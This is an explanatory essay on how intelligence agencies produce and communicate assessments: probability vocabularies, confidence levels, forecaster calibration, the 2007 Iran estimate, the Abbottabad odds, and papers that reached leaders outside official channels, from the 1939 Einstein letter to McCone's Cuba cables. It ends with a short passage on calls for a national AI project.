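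The British practice gives ministers a single assessment to plan with and makes it harder to pick whichever agency's view is most convenient. Because the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence help write the assessment, they are less likely to dismiss it as someone else's opinion. US officials have at times wanted a single assessment too. During the Cold War, estimates of Soviet nuclear forces gave military planners and arms control negotiators an agreed set of figures.

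Allowing dissent doesn't guarantee that it gets recorded. In September 1962 the US agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, suspected that it would and cabled his doubts from his honeymoon in France. The estimate did not include his doubts, although its conclusions were officially his.

The choice between the two systems probably matters less than whether the summary states how weak the evidence is. Butler's committee wanted the JIC to state any significant limits of the intelligence alongside its key judgments, where a busy minister would see them. It did not recommend American-style footnotes.

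### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The 2007 estimate on Iran caused trouble because of how it defined "nuclear weapons program". The US government released the estimate's key judgments in early December that year. They opened with the agencies' judgment "with high confidence that in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined the program as work on designing a weapon and any secret work on converting or enriching uranium. The definition excluded the conversion and enrichment that Iran had declared to inspectors as civilian.

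The exclusion mattered because a bomb requires both a working design and enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the nuclear material is usually harder to get. Iran was openly enriching uranium at Natanz, and the same kind of centrifuges could make material for a bomb. So under the estimate's definition, Iran could get much closer to a bomb without having a "nuclear weapons program".

Specialists knew this, but many other people took the sentence to mean that Iran had given up trying to get a bomb. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president, declared a great victory. Much less attention went to the second half of the sentence, in which the agencies judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. The key judgments also noted that Energy and the NIC had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the entire program.

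The analysts had written for officials who already knew about Natanz. Thomas Fingar, the NIC's chairman at the time, later said they had not expected to publish the text. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that in retrospect he would have described the program differently, since weapon design was probably its least significant part. The agencies could have opened with "Iran stopped designing a nuclear weapon in 2003 but is still enriching uranium, which it could use in a bomb." That sentence is only slightly longer than the original and doesn't need a footnote.

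Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir, *Decision Points*, that he had disliked the idea of releasing the judgments but was certain they would leak. He complained that the estimate had undermined diplomacy, and added, "It also tied my hands on the military side." He asked how he could have explained attacking the nuclear facilities of a country that his own intelligence agencies said had no active weapons program.

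Bush understood that Iran was still enriching uranium, but he worried about how the first sentence would look to the public and to the governments whose support he needed. His account doesn't show that he would have ordered an attack if the agencies had worded that sentence differently.

Congress had asked for this estimate by law, along with an unclassified summary. Two years later, when it wanted regular information on the nuclear ambitions of several countries and groups, it asked the director of national intelligence for reports every two years instead of an NIE. The Congressional Research Service saw an emerging consensus that public summaries lose some of the nuance of classified judgments.

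### The National Intelligence Council in 2026

The NIC has lost many of its senior people. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard dismissed its chair and vice chair after the council judged that Venezuela's government was most likely not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. That judgment contradicted Trump's legal rationale for deporting alleged members without due process. By late June 2026 about 20 more people had left, some by choice, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). They included senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe. ODNI also put Will Ruger, who effectively led the council, on administrative leave.

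Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* describes the council's national intelligence officers as the government's most senior experts on their subjects. Without them, the council may find it harder to settle disputes between agencies or explain a dissent clearly.

ODNI had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half that by July 2026, according to congressional aides cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Jay Clayton has since tried to reverse some of the cuts by asking some former staff to return, according to an NBC News report relayed in November by Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). A US official quoted in The Straits Times said that Gabbard had not used the council but that Clayton recognizes its value.

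Clayton can't rebuild it alone, because most of its staff come on loan from other agencies, especially the CIA. In late November, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend people and that Clayton was struggling to find analysts.

The council has continued to produce some assessments. Griffin cites a March 2026 Washington Post report on a leaked NIC paper. The paper concluded that even a large-scale US assault would be unlikely to oust Iran's leadership. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and the administration declined to say whether anyone had briefed Trump on the paper before he ordered the operation.

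## What do leaders understand by "likely" and "moderate confidence"?

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies finished an NIE on whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would invade Yugoslavia. It concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recounts in his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw NIEs, and he replied that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower.

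Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. One had been thinking of about 20 percent, another of about 80 percent, and the rest fell in between. A government might draw up contingency plans if the chance of an attack were 20 percent, but start shipping weapons if it were 80 percent. The fact that no attack came doesn't show that the 20 percent estimate was right, because an event with a 65 percent chance still fails to happen about one time in three.

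### Giving the words numbers

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, drew up a chart of what each phrase should mean. Their first version had eleven phrases, which made finer distinctions than the evidence could support, so they started again with five. "Almost certain" meant about 93 percent, "probable" about 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" about 30 and "almost certainly not" about 7, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They kept "possible" for events whose odds analysts couldn't estimate, and they banned phrases such as "serious possibility".

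Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that a writer could convey only a general sense of such uncertain matters, and one of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent gave up on getting the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary, but the US and British governments now each have one. The US scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets ODNI's analytic standards. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts, gives the British scale in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

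| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
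| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The two scales are similar but differ in the middle. An American analyst who thinks an event has a 40 percent chance should call it "unlikely", while a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility". A minister who reads both papers could reasonably think the two countries disagree. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, and an exactly even chance falls into one of them. Kent wanted to ban phrases like "realistic possibility", although this one now has a range attached.

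Even for a reader who knows the scale, "likely" covers a wide range of probabilities. If Country X's cyber unit is "likely" preparing to cut its neighbour's power, the chance that it isn't could be anywhere from 20 to 45 percent on the US scale. Kent worried about how "unlikely" would sound. A 30 percent chance of disaster is highly significant, but a busy reader who sees it described as "unlikely" may stop thinking about it.

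### How readers translate the words

The official ranges help only if readers use them. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other phrases. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the former CIA officer Richards Heuer, describes a later experiment in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. The officers broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on the rest.

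Official definitions can also differ widely from ordinary usage. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for chances above 90 percent. But when researchers asked roughly 350 Americans what the phrase meant, the answers implied a range starting at 65 or 75 percent, depending on the method of calculation. People who read the panel's reports without its definitions will tend to underestimate how sure the scientists are.

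Such a misreading may have contributed to the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had judged that the plan had a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, who worked on their review, had in mind odds of about 30 to 70, but "fair" can also mean "pretty good". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites an account in which Gray was still troubled sixteen years later that he had not insisted on figures.

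The simplest remedy is to put the definitions where the reader will see them. British assessments include the yardstick, and NIC papers carry a text box that explains their terms. During the war in Ukraine, Defence Intelligence's *Communicating probability* explained the vocabulary to the British public too, because the agency was posting its assessments on Twitter. But readers can easily skip a text box, and a policymaker who hears "likely" in conversation with an aide won't see the definitions at all.

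### What confidence adds

A confidence level can indicate whether a probability is likely to change soon. Suppose the agencies put the chance that a unit in Country X will attack a neighbour's power grid at 60 percent. That figure might come from long experience of similar units, six in ten of which went on to attack, in which case another week of spying would change it very little. Or it might come from one intercepted message, with an agent inside the unit due to report on Friday. His report might raise the figure to 90 percent or lower it to 15. (If the first outcome has a 60 percent chance, today's figure is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 15 = 60.) The neighbour's energy minister faces the same probability in both cases, but in the second she has a good reason to wait until Friday before shutting anything down.

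In practice, "confidence" has meant several things at once. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates three of them: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could differ about the probability, and how much new information might change it. A minister deciding whether to wait mostly needs to know the third, but she can't tell from "moderate confidence" which one the analyst meant.

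American analysts have had trouble with the term as well. An internal National Intelligence University paper (2024), written around 2019 and released five years later, found that agencies used different criteria for high, moderate and low confidence. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq used confidence levels without defining them. A 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels either, and analysts seem to have defaulted to "moderate" in most products.

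Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow statements that mixed the two scales. "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" could sound like two hedges. These complaints led ODNI to require that the two be kept apart, in NIC papers and PDB items from 2013 and at all the agencies from 2015. The university's paper found that confusion continued, partly because the two scales can't be fully separated. Its example was a prediction that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, followed by a statement of low confidence. This makes no sense, because an analyst with poor evidence shouldn't be almost certain.

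Britain is more explicit about what goes into the rating. Analysts there rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or volatile the subject is. According to PHIA, they also add a statement identifying the source of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. That statement is probably more useful to a minister than a rating of "moderate confidence" alone, because being told "we have one source, and he has never met the unit's commander" suggests a question she can ask.

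Davis recommended something similar for when a policymaker interrupts a briefing and demands a bare prediction. The analyst should take an extra minute to explain what is driving events and which assumptions the prediction depends on. In the invented case, she might say that an attack is likely if the unit's commander keeps his job. If he loses it next week, the minister will know that the prediction needs to be reconsidered.

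### Calibration and the Brier score

Analysts can use the official terms consistently and still be wrong too often. We can test for this by measuring their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the statements she rates at 70 percent turn out to be true. We can learn almost nothing from a single miss, because even a good forecaster should be wrong three times in ten when she says "70 percent".

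If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster tells the rainy days from the dry ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Someone who says "75 percent" about a true statement scores (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625, while someone who always says "50 percent" scores 0.25 whatever happens.

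*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports the largest public test of how national security officials estimate probabilities. Between 2015 and 2023, Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four defense colleges in North America and Europe, collecting 63,130 judgments. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

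When the officials said "90 percent", the statements were true 57 percent of the time. We can score each statement by its squared error, so lower scores are better. Out of 100 such statements, the 57 true ones score (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01 each, and the 43 false ones score 0.9², or 0.81 each, for an average of 0.354. If the officials had said "57 percent" each time, they would have averaged 0.245. The difference of 0.109 is the square of the gap between 90 and 57 percent. The officials would also have scored better by saying "50 percent" every time (0.25) or by giving random numbers (0.335).

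Overestimating the chance of success can lead an official to approve raids that are not worth launching. Suppose a failed raid does three times as much harm as a successful one does good, so that a raid is worth launching only if its chance of success is above 75 percent. An official who believes that each of 100 such raids has a 90 percent chance of success will approve them all and expect ten to fail. At the true success rate of 57 percent, the expected number of failures is 43.

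Across all the numerical questions, the officials' average score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than they would have by answering "50 percent" every time. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more probable tended to be true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out this advantage. When they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

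The officials also tended to give too high a probability to whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chances that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent. A president who asks "Is Country X preparing an attack?" may therefore get a higher probability of an attack than one who asks "What is Country X doing?" Analysts can guard against this by giving odds for several explanations at once.

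### Are the analysts overconfident too?

Friedman's participants answered a survey in a few minutes, without doing research or consulting colleagues. Finished assessments go through much more work, and the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. The best-known study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes's *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), checked 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat against what later happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as events they rated as probable happened more often than they had said.

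Friedman cites two smaller studies with different results. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US estimates and found that early ones were quite overconfident but later ones improved. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by US analysts and found them overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

The Canadian analysts may have done better because they had time, reviewers and expert knowledge, or because many of their forecasts were easy. Friedman's questions may also have been harder than the ones officials face at work. Whatever the reason, the difference affects how a policymaker should correct the advice she receives. Friedman suggests treating something that seems likely as closer to 60 percent than 90, and correcting other people's advice the same way. This would help with the officials in his survey, but it would make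 the Canadian forecasts worse. If an underconfident analyst says "80 percent" about events that happen 90 percent of the time, a policymaker who lowers that to 60 makes the estimate less accurate. To know which correction to make, she needs the analyst's track record, which few policymakers ever see.

A short warning did help. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of 689 participants spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 participants who didn't see the warning. The improvement came almost entirely from greater caution. But 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to every question, and because each participant took only one survey, it's unclear how long the improvement would last.

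### The odds on Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to attack a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where CIA analysts thought Osama bin Laden might be living. Mark Bowden reports in *The Finish* (2012) that Obama's advisers gave him very different odds. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 percent. Most of the others put it at about 80 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Obama said it was fifty-fifty. He later told Bowden that the percentages had disguised the uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information.

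The advisers had seen much the same evidence, all of it circumstantial. Nobody had a photograph of Bin Laden's face or a source inside the house. Their estimates differed mostly because they weighed this evidence differently. The team leader had followed the trail for years, and his 95 percent may have meant that he could think of no other good explanation for such a house. Morell remembered the mistaken judgment about Iraq's weapons, which had also rested on a circumstantial case, and his 60 percent may have included an allowance for the agency making a similar mistake. An adviser at 40 percent thought that Bin Laden probably wasn't there, but that is still a very high probability for any one house. Some advisers may also have mixed probability with confidence, using a figure like 60 percent partly to express that the evidence was thin.

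A president could combine such estimates in more than one way. The simple average of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent is 69 percent. Another method converts them to odds of 19, 4, 1.5 and 0.67 to 1 and takes the geometric mean, which is about 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The second result is higher because the method gives more weight to a forecaster who is close to certain.

Multiplying the four odds together would give 76 to 1, or about 99 percent. This would be right only if each adviser had started from even odds and then seen separate evidence. But the advisers had read the same file, so their views were not independent. A sensible combined estimate is therefore about 70 or 75 percent, although a president who knew the advisers' past records would do better to weight their views accordingly.

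Taken as a literal probability, Obama's "fifty-fifty" threw away information, because most of his advisers thought Bin Laden was probably there. But he may have meant that he couldn't resolve their disagreement and wanted to know whether the raid was worth launching even at 50 percent. That would be a sound way to decide. If the benefit of finding Bin Laden was three times the harm of raiding the wrong house, the raid made sense at any probability above 25 percent, and the advisers didn't need to settle whether the probability was 40 or 95 percent. If the benefit and harm were equal, the threshold was 50 percent, and their disagreement mattered a great deal because 40 percent was too low to justify the raid.

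The mission was also less likely to succeed than Bin Laden was to be there, because the commandos could find him and still fail. If there was a 70 percent chance that he was there and an 80 percent chance that the commandos would succeed once they found him, the overall chance of success was 56 percent, which is close to a coin toss. Obama ordered the raid, and Bin Laden was there, but one outcome doesn't prove that the team leader's 95 percent was the best estimate. Events that a well-calibrated adviser rates at 60 percent also happen about six times in ten.

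### The case against numbers

Obama's complaint resembles the main official objection to percentages, that they look more exact than they are. PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. The NIC has told readers that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in 1976, with letters to show confidence in the sources, but dropped the trial. By 2015 it was telling analysts in its guidance not to use percentages for likelihood.

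*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments to compare how 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online responded to probabilities in words and in numbers. Participants who saw numbers were less willing to support proposed risky actions and more open to gathering further information. If numbers created an illusion of rigor, they should have had the opposite effect.

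One possible reason is that a number makes the chance of failure hard to miss. When General Stanley McChrystal asked Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009, he wrote that this offered "the best prospect for success". That could have been true even if the extra soldiers only raised the chance of success from 10 to 15 percent. If he had written "15 percent", Obama would have had to ask whether that chance justified sending them. However, the survey respondents were judging imagined decisions, and a president in a real crisis may react differently.

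In the experiments, participants who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used percentages than when they used words, especially if they were poor at estimating to begin with. In the later survey of defense colleges, Friedman found little difference in overconfidence between the two. Statements that participants called "almost certain" were true only 68 percent of the time. These results suggest that analysts need practice and feedback before they give leaders percentages, and that keeping to words won't prevent overconfidence.

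To justify using numbers, analysts must also be able to make fine distinctions between probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to the broad categories that verbal scales use made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information, at least on questions that had a clear answer by a set date. An analyst who is unsure of the exact figure can give a range, such as "60 to 75 percent", which is still narrower than the official "likely".

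Some analysts resist numbers for fear of blame. If an analyst gives an attack a 20 percent chance and it happens, a senator can quote the figure at a hearing. "We cannot rule out an attack" is safer because the analyst can defend it whatever happens. The experiments on how readers respond to numbers didn't measure what happens to analysts after a bad outcome.

But vague wording also prevents analysts from showing that they were right. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect" (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). The reviewers admitted that some wording had been equivocal enough to allow a wide margin of error. They also noted that the committee had failed to foresee the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the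 North Korean invasion of the South, failures that a score based only on written forecasts would leave out.

US reviewers now grade a sample of intelligence papers each year on a scale from 0 to 3 against ODNI's analytic standards. They leave out one of the standards, accuracy, because it is so difficult to judge. Friedman adds that US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on accuracy, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Scoring analysts on hundreds of forecasts would be fairer to them than holding a hearing about one, since a well-calibrated analyst could show that events she gave a 20 percent chance happen about one time in five.

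## How do papers reach leaders outside official channels?

Papers sometimes reach a president or prime minister without the drafting, coordination and approval that an official assessment goes through. For example, a friend of the president may deliver a letter by hand, or an official may write a memo to his boss and hope the boss will pass it on. Usually no other agency has reviewed the paper or recorded a dissent. The best-known cases occurred between 1939 and 1983.

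### Two papers on the atomic bomb

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He had no way to reach President Franklin Roosevelt, so he drafted a two-page letter for Albert Einstein to sign. The letter asked Roosevelt for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists and for help finding money for experiments. Szilard gave it to Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt.

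The letter was dated 2 August, but Germany invaded Poland on 1 September and Sachs did not see the president until 11 October. By his own account, he read aloud a summary he had written, and Roosevelt told an aide that this required action. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, who ran the government's standards laboratory. It met ten days after Sachs's visit and soon recommended spending $6,000 on materials. Roosevelt granted both requests, but on such a small scale that American work moved slowly for the next two years.

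Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, knew no one in the British government with the authority to act on their findings. In March 1940 they wrote a short memorandum in two parts, one technical and one for readers who knew no physics. They had calculated that an atomic bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, while earlier estimates for ordinary uranium were in tons. They suggested a way to separate the rare form and advised the government to find out whether Germany was buying uranium.

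They gave the paper to Mark Oliphant, the head of their department. He sent it to Henry Tizard, who chaired a government committee on science and air warfare, and Tizard had a group of physicists, known as the MAUD Committee, examine it. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and Winston Churchill approved the project at the end of August. Briggs also received the British findings, but he locked them in his safe. Oliphant discovered this when he visited the United States that summer, and he lobbied American scientists himself. In October Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime research, described the findings to the president, who approved a much larger effort. The two outsiders' memorandum probably contributed more to the American bomb than the letter Roosevelt had heard in person.

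The memorandum also greatly underestimated the critical mass of uranium-235. A bare sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms to sustain an explosive chain reaction, about 80 times what Frisch and Peierls had calculated. After fifteen months of experiments and calculations, the MAUD Committee raised the estimate for a bomb to about 25 pounds. The main conclusion still held, because an aircraft could carry either amount.

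### Kennan's telegram

The Long Telegram of February 1946 began as an official message. The State Department had asked George Kennan, then in charge of the embassy in Moscow, to explain Soviet behavior after a hostile speech by Stalin. He replied with more than 5,000 words, arguing that Soviet leaders needed foreign enemies to justify their rule but would back down when they met firm resistance.

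James Forrestal, the navy secretary, had George Kennan's Long Telegram copied and made it required reading for hundreds of senior officers, and perhaps thousands, by Kennan's later estimate. Forrestal was already looking for an argument of this kind and had commissioned a study of Soviet ideology from a professor at Smith College.

The telegram made Kennan's career. He came home to teach at the National War College, and by the following year he was running the State Department's policy planning. The telegram's effect on policy is harder to judge, because President Truman was already losing patience with Moscow. Kennan had made similar arguments for about eighteen months with little response. He wrote in his memoirs that the department would have disapproved of the telegram six months earlier, and that it would have seemed redundant six months later.

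### McCone's cables from France

John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had warned about Soviet missiles in Cuba before he cabled his doubts from his honeymoon in September 1962. *Prelude to Crisis*, a CIA collection of declassified documents, includes his record of raising the possibility with senior officials on 10 August and with President Kennedy on 22 and 23 August. After he left to get married, a U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites on the island on 29 August, and McCone concluded that they were meant to stop American planes from seeing what the Soviets installed next.

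The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes the cables that CIA Director John McCone sent to his deputy, Marshall Carter, in September 1962. On 7 September McCone wrote of a "hunch" that the Soviets might send short-range missiles to Cuba. Three days later he suggested they might send medium-range ones and asked the Board of National Estimates to study Soviet motives. The Board replied that there were more reasonable explanations for the anti-aircraft sites. In their estimate of 19 September, the agencies judged that sending such missiles would be a bigger risk than Moscow had so far been willing to take. McCone objected the next day, after they had approved and released the estimate.

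Nobody appears to have passed the cables to Kennedy. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's executive director, later reviewed how they were handled and found no evidence that the contents of the first had left the agency. But he noted that Carter remembered showing it to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, the day after it arrived. Kirkpatrick presumed that Carter had not sent it further because the officials concerned had heard the same warning from McCone in August.

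Meanwhile the White House was cutting back the flights that could have settled the question. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes a meeting on 10 September at which Bundy and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, replaced one long flight over Cuba with four shorter ones, two of which would stay outside its airspace. Carter didn't mention the change in his cables, and McCone learned how far the coverage had shrunk only when he returned on 24 September. On 4 October he confronted senior officials, apparently with a map of the areas no plane had photographed. A U-2 flew over western Cuba on 14 October, and analysts found the missiles in its pictures the next day. Recognizable missile equipment had reached that area on 17 or 18 September, so a flight might have found it almost four weeks earlier.

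### Meyer's memo on Soviet decline

In November 1983, *Why Is the World So Dangerous?*, by Herbert Meyer, vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, told the director and deputy director of central intelligence that "if present trends continue" the United States would win the Cold War. Meyer argued that the Soviet economy was growing by less than 2 percent a year while military spending grew by 4 percent, that the non-Russian nationalities wanted their freedom, and that Moscow would find Eastern Europe increasingly hard to control. He thought that if the Soviet Union did not overtake the United States within roughly twenty years, it never would. He feared that some Soviet leaders would also see this and gamble on an attack while they still could. He conceded that he couldn't prove his case with intercepts, photographs or stolen documents.

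It is less clear who read the memo. American Thinker's *Herb Meyer* (2011) lists President Reagan among its readers. Power Line's *Herbert Meyer RIP* (2019) relays a story Meyer told its author privately. In that story, officials tried to keep the memo from Reagan, and Meyer addressed it to the director, William Casey, because he knew Casey would pass it on. Both articles are admiring, and the second relies on Meyer's own account. The Reagan Library holds a later memo in which Meyer repeats the argument, which suggests at least a version of the argument reached the White House.

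Even if Reagan read the original, it probably told him little that he didn't already believe. Meyer quoted Reagan's own 1981 speech at Notre Dame, in which Reagan called Soviet communism a chapter of history whose last pages were being written. Casey had already seen the argument in April, when Meyer told him in *The US and the World* (1983) that the United States might be starting to win. No known decision can be traced to the November memo.

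### What a paper needs, tested on Cuba

The successful cases suggest that leaders take up a paper when it is short and well timed, has a sponsor with access to them, and offers a clear next step. McCone's failure is a useful test of each condition.

Sachs, Oliphant, Forrestal and Casey all had access that the writers lacked or needed help getting. McCone already had access, since he ran the CIA and had twice warned Kennedy in person, but Kennedy's advisers didn't trust him. He was a wealthy Republican in a Democratic administration, and Holland reports that soon after his August warnings he proposed staging a fake attack on the US base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro. A warning about missiles from him could look like another argument for an invasion.

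A sponsor is useful partly because the reader may trust the sponsor more than the writer. In late September 1962, CIA officers had reports of secret missile work near San Cristóbal in western Cuba, but they worried that the White House would discount anything with the CIA's name on it. They took the evidence to a colonel at the Defense Intelligence Agency and asked him to request a reconnaissance flight. His agency's recommendation put San Cristóbal at the top of the target list.

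Brevity matters less than writers might expect. Kennan's telegram was very long for a cable and Meyer's memo ran to eight pages, while McCone expressed his hunch in a single sentence. Sachs had a letter of only two pages, but he still read his summary aloud to make sure Roosevelt heard it.

Timing hurt McCone. His last cable arrived a day after the agencies had approved the estimate he wanted to change. His earlier cables arrived just after one U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace and another had been lost over China, while Kennedy wanted to avoid attention to Cuba before the November elections. But explaining a paper's success by its timing can be circular, because it's easy to decide the moment was right once the paper has succeeded. If Kennedy had ordered more flights in mid-September, historians would probably praise McCone's timing.

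Proposing a clear next step can help a paper reach leaders. In the cable containing his first hunch about missiles, McCone also told Carter that he might suggest to Rusk a joint policy on Cuba with selected Latin American countries. According to the CIA's compilation of the cables, Carter reported the next day that he had spoken to Rusk, who was very appreciative. McCone gave no instruction to tell anyone about the hunch. He did ask for frequent flights, and Carter pressed for low-level ones without success. That request was clear, but granting it could have been much riskier than Roosevelt's first step, which had cost $6,000. In October the CIA estimated the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six, and Bundy feared that a lost plane would bring demands for an invasion.

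McCone therefore met most of the conditions and still failed. He lacked a reader who trusted his motives and could easily act on his advice. Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, thought that even if McCone had campaigned in Washington, the other intelligence chiefs and the four Soviet experts whose advice Kennedy valued most would have opposed him.

### The papers nobody remembers

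These cases are famous because someone acted on the paper or because its writer turned out to be right, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose leaders receive 200 papers that contradict the official view, and 20 of them are right. If historians write about 18 of the right ones and two of the wrong ones, 90 percent of the famous papers are right, but a leader who trusts every such paper because of the famous ones will be wrong 90 percent of the time.

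Hindsight also makes the papers that survive look more accurate than they were. Power Line's *Why Is the World Not So Dangerous* (2013), written by a historian of the Reagan years, calls Meyer's memo the most interesting document he found in ten years of research. He concedes that Meyer's timeline was too slow but considers the dynamic "exactly right". Meyer did foresee the Soviet collapse, but he also wrote that massive economic reform did not have "the slightest chance", less than two years before Mikhail Gorbachev took power and began reforming. He expected Moscow to use force in Eastern Europe before long, but in 1989 it let the governments there fall.

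Hal Ford, a colleague on the council, answered Meyer six days later in a paper also titled *Why Is the World So Dangerous?* (Ford, 1983). He accepted that the Soviet Union might be weaker than most people thought, but accused Meyer of picking the facts that suited him. Ford's guess that the Cold War might still confront "our grandchildren" was badly wrong. But he correctly doubted that Soviet leaders would gamble on a desperate attack, reasoning that they were patient and knew what a large war would do to their country. Someone deciding how to treat Moscow in 1984 needed both papers, but only Meyer's became famous.

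McCone's reputation has benefited in a similar way. He wrongly believed the anti-aircraft sites were there to keep American planes from seeing the missiles. As Holland notes, the Soviets planned to use the sites against an air attack, and Nikita Khrushchev thought camouflage would hide the missiles.

To find out which conditions matter, we would need a list of papers that leaders ignored, and nobody has one. We know of a few that failed because their authors were already famous. In March 1945 Einstein signed another letter to Roosevelt, as he had in 1939, this time asking him to see Szilard, who was now worried about how the government would use the bomb. Roosevelt died on 12 April, apparently without having seen the letter. That July Szilard and 69 other scientists petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had been given public surrender terms and refused them.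 They sent the petition through the army's chain of command, and Truman almost certainly never saw it.

### "Situational Awareness" and the call for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages, on the internet, where officials could read it without an intermediary. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027, and that the leading AI companies were not protecting their secrets from China. He predicted that the US government would eventually take charge of AI development in a national project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project.

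In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive field. It also wanted long-term government contracts for AI companies and priority for their supplies.

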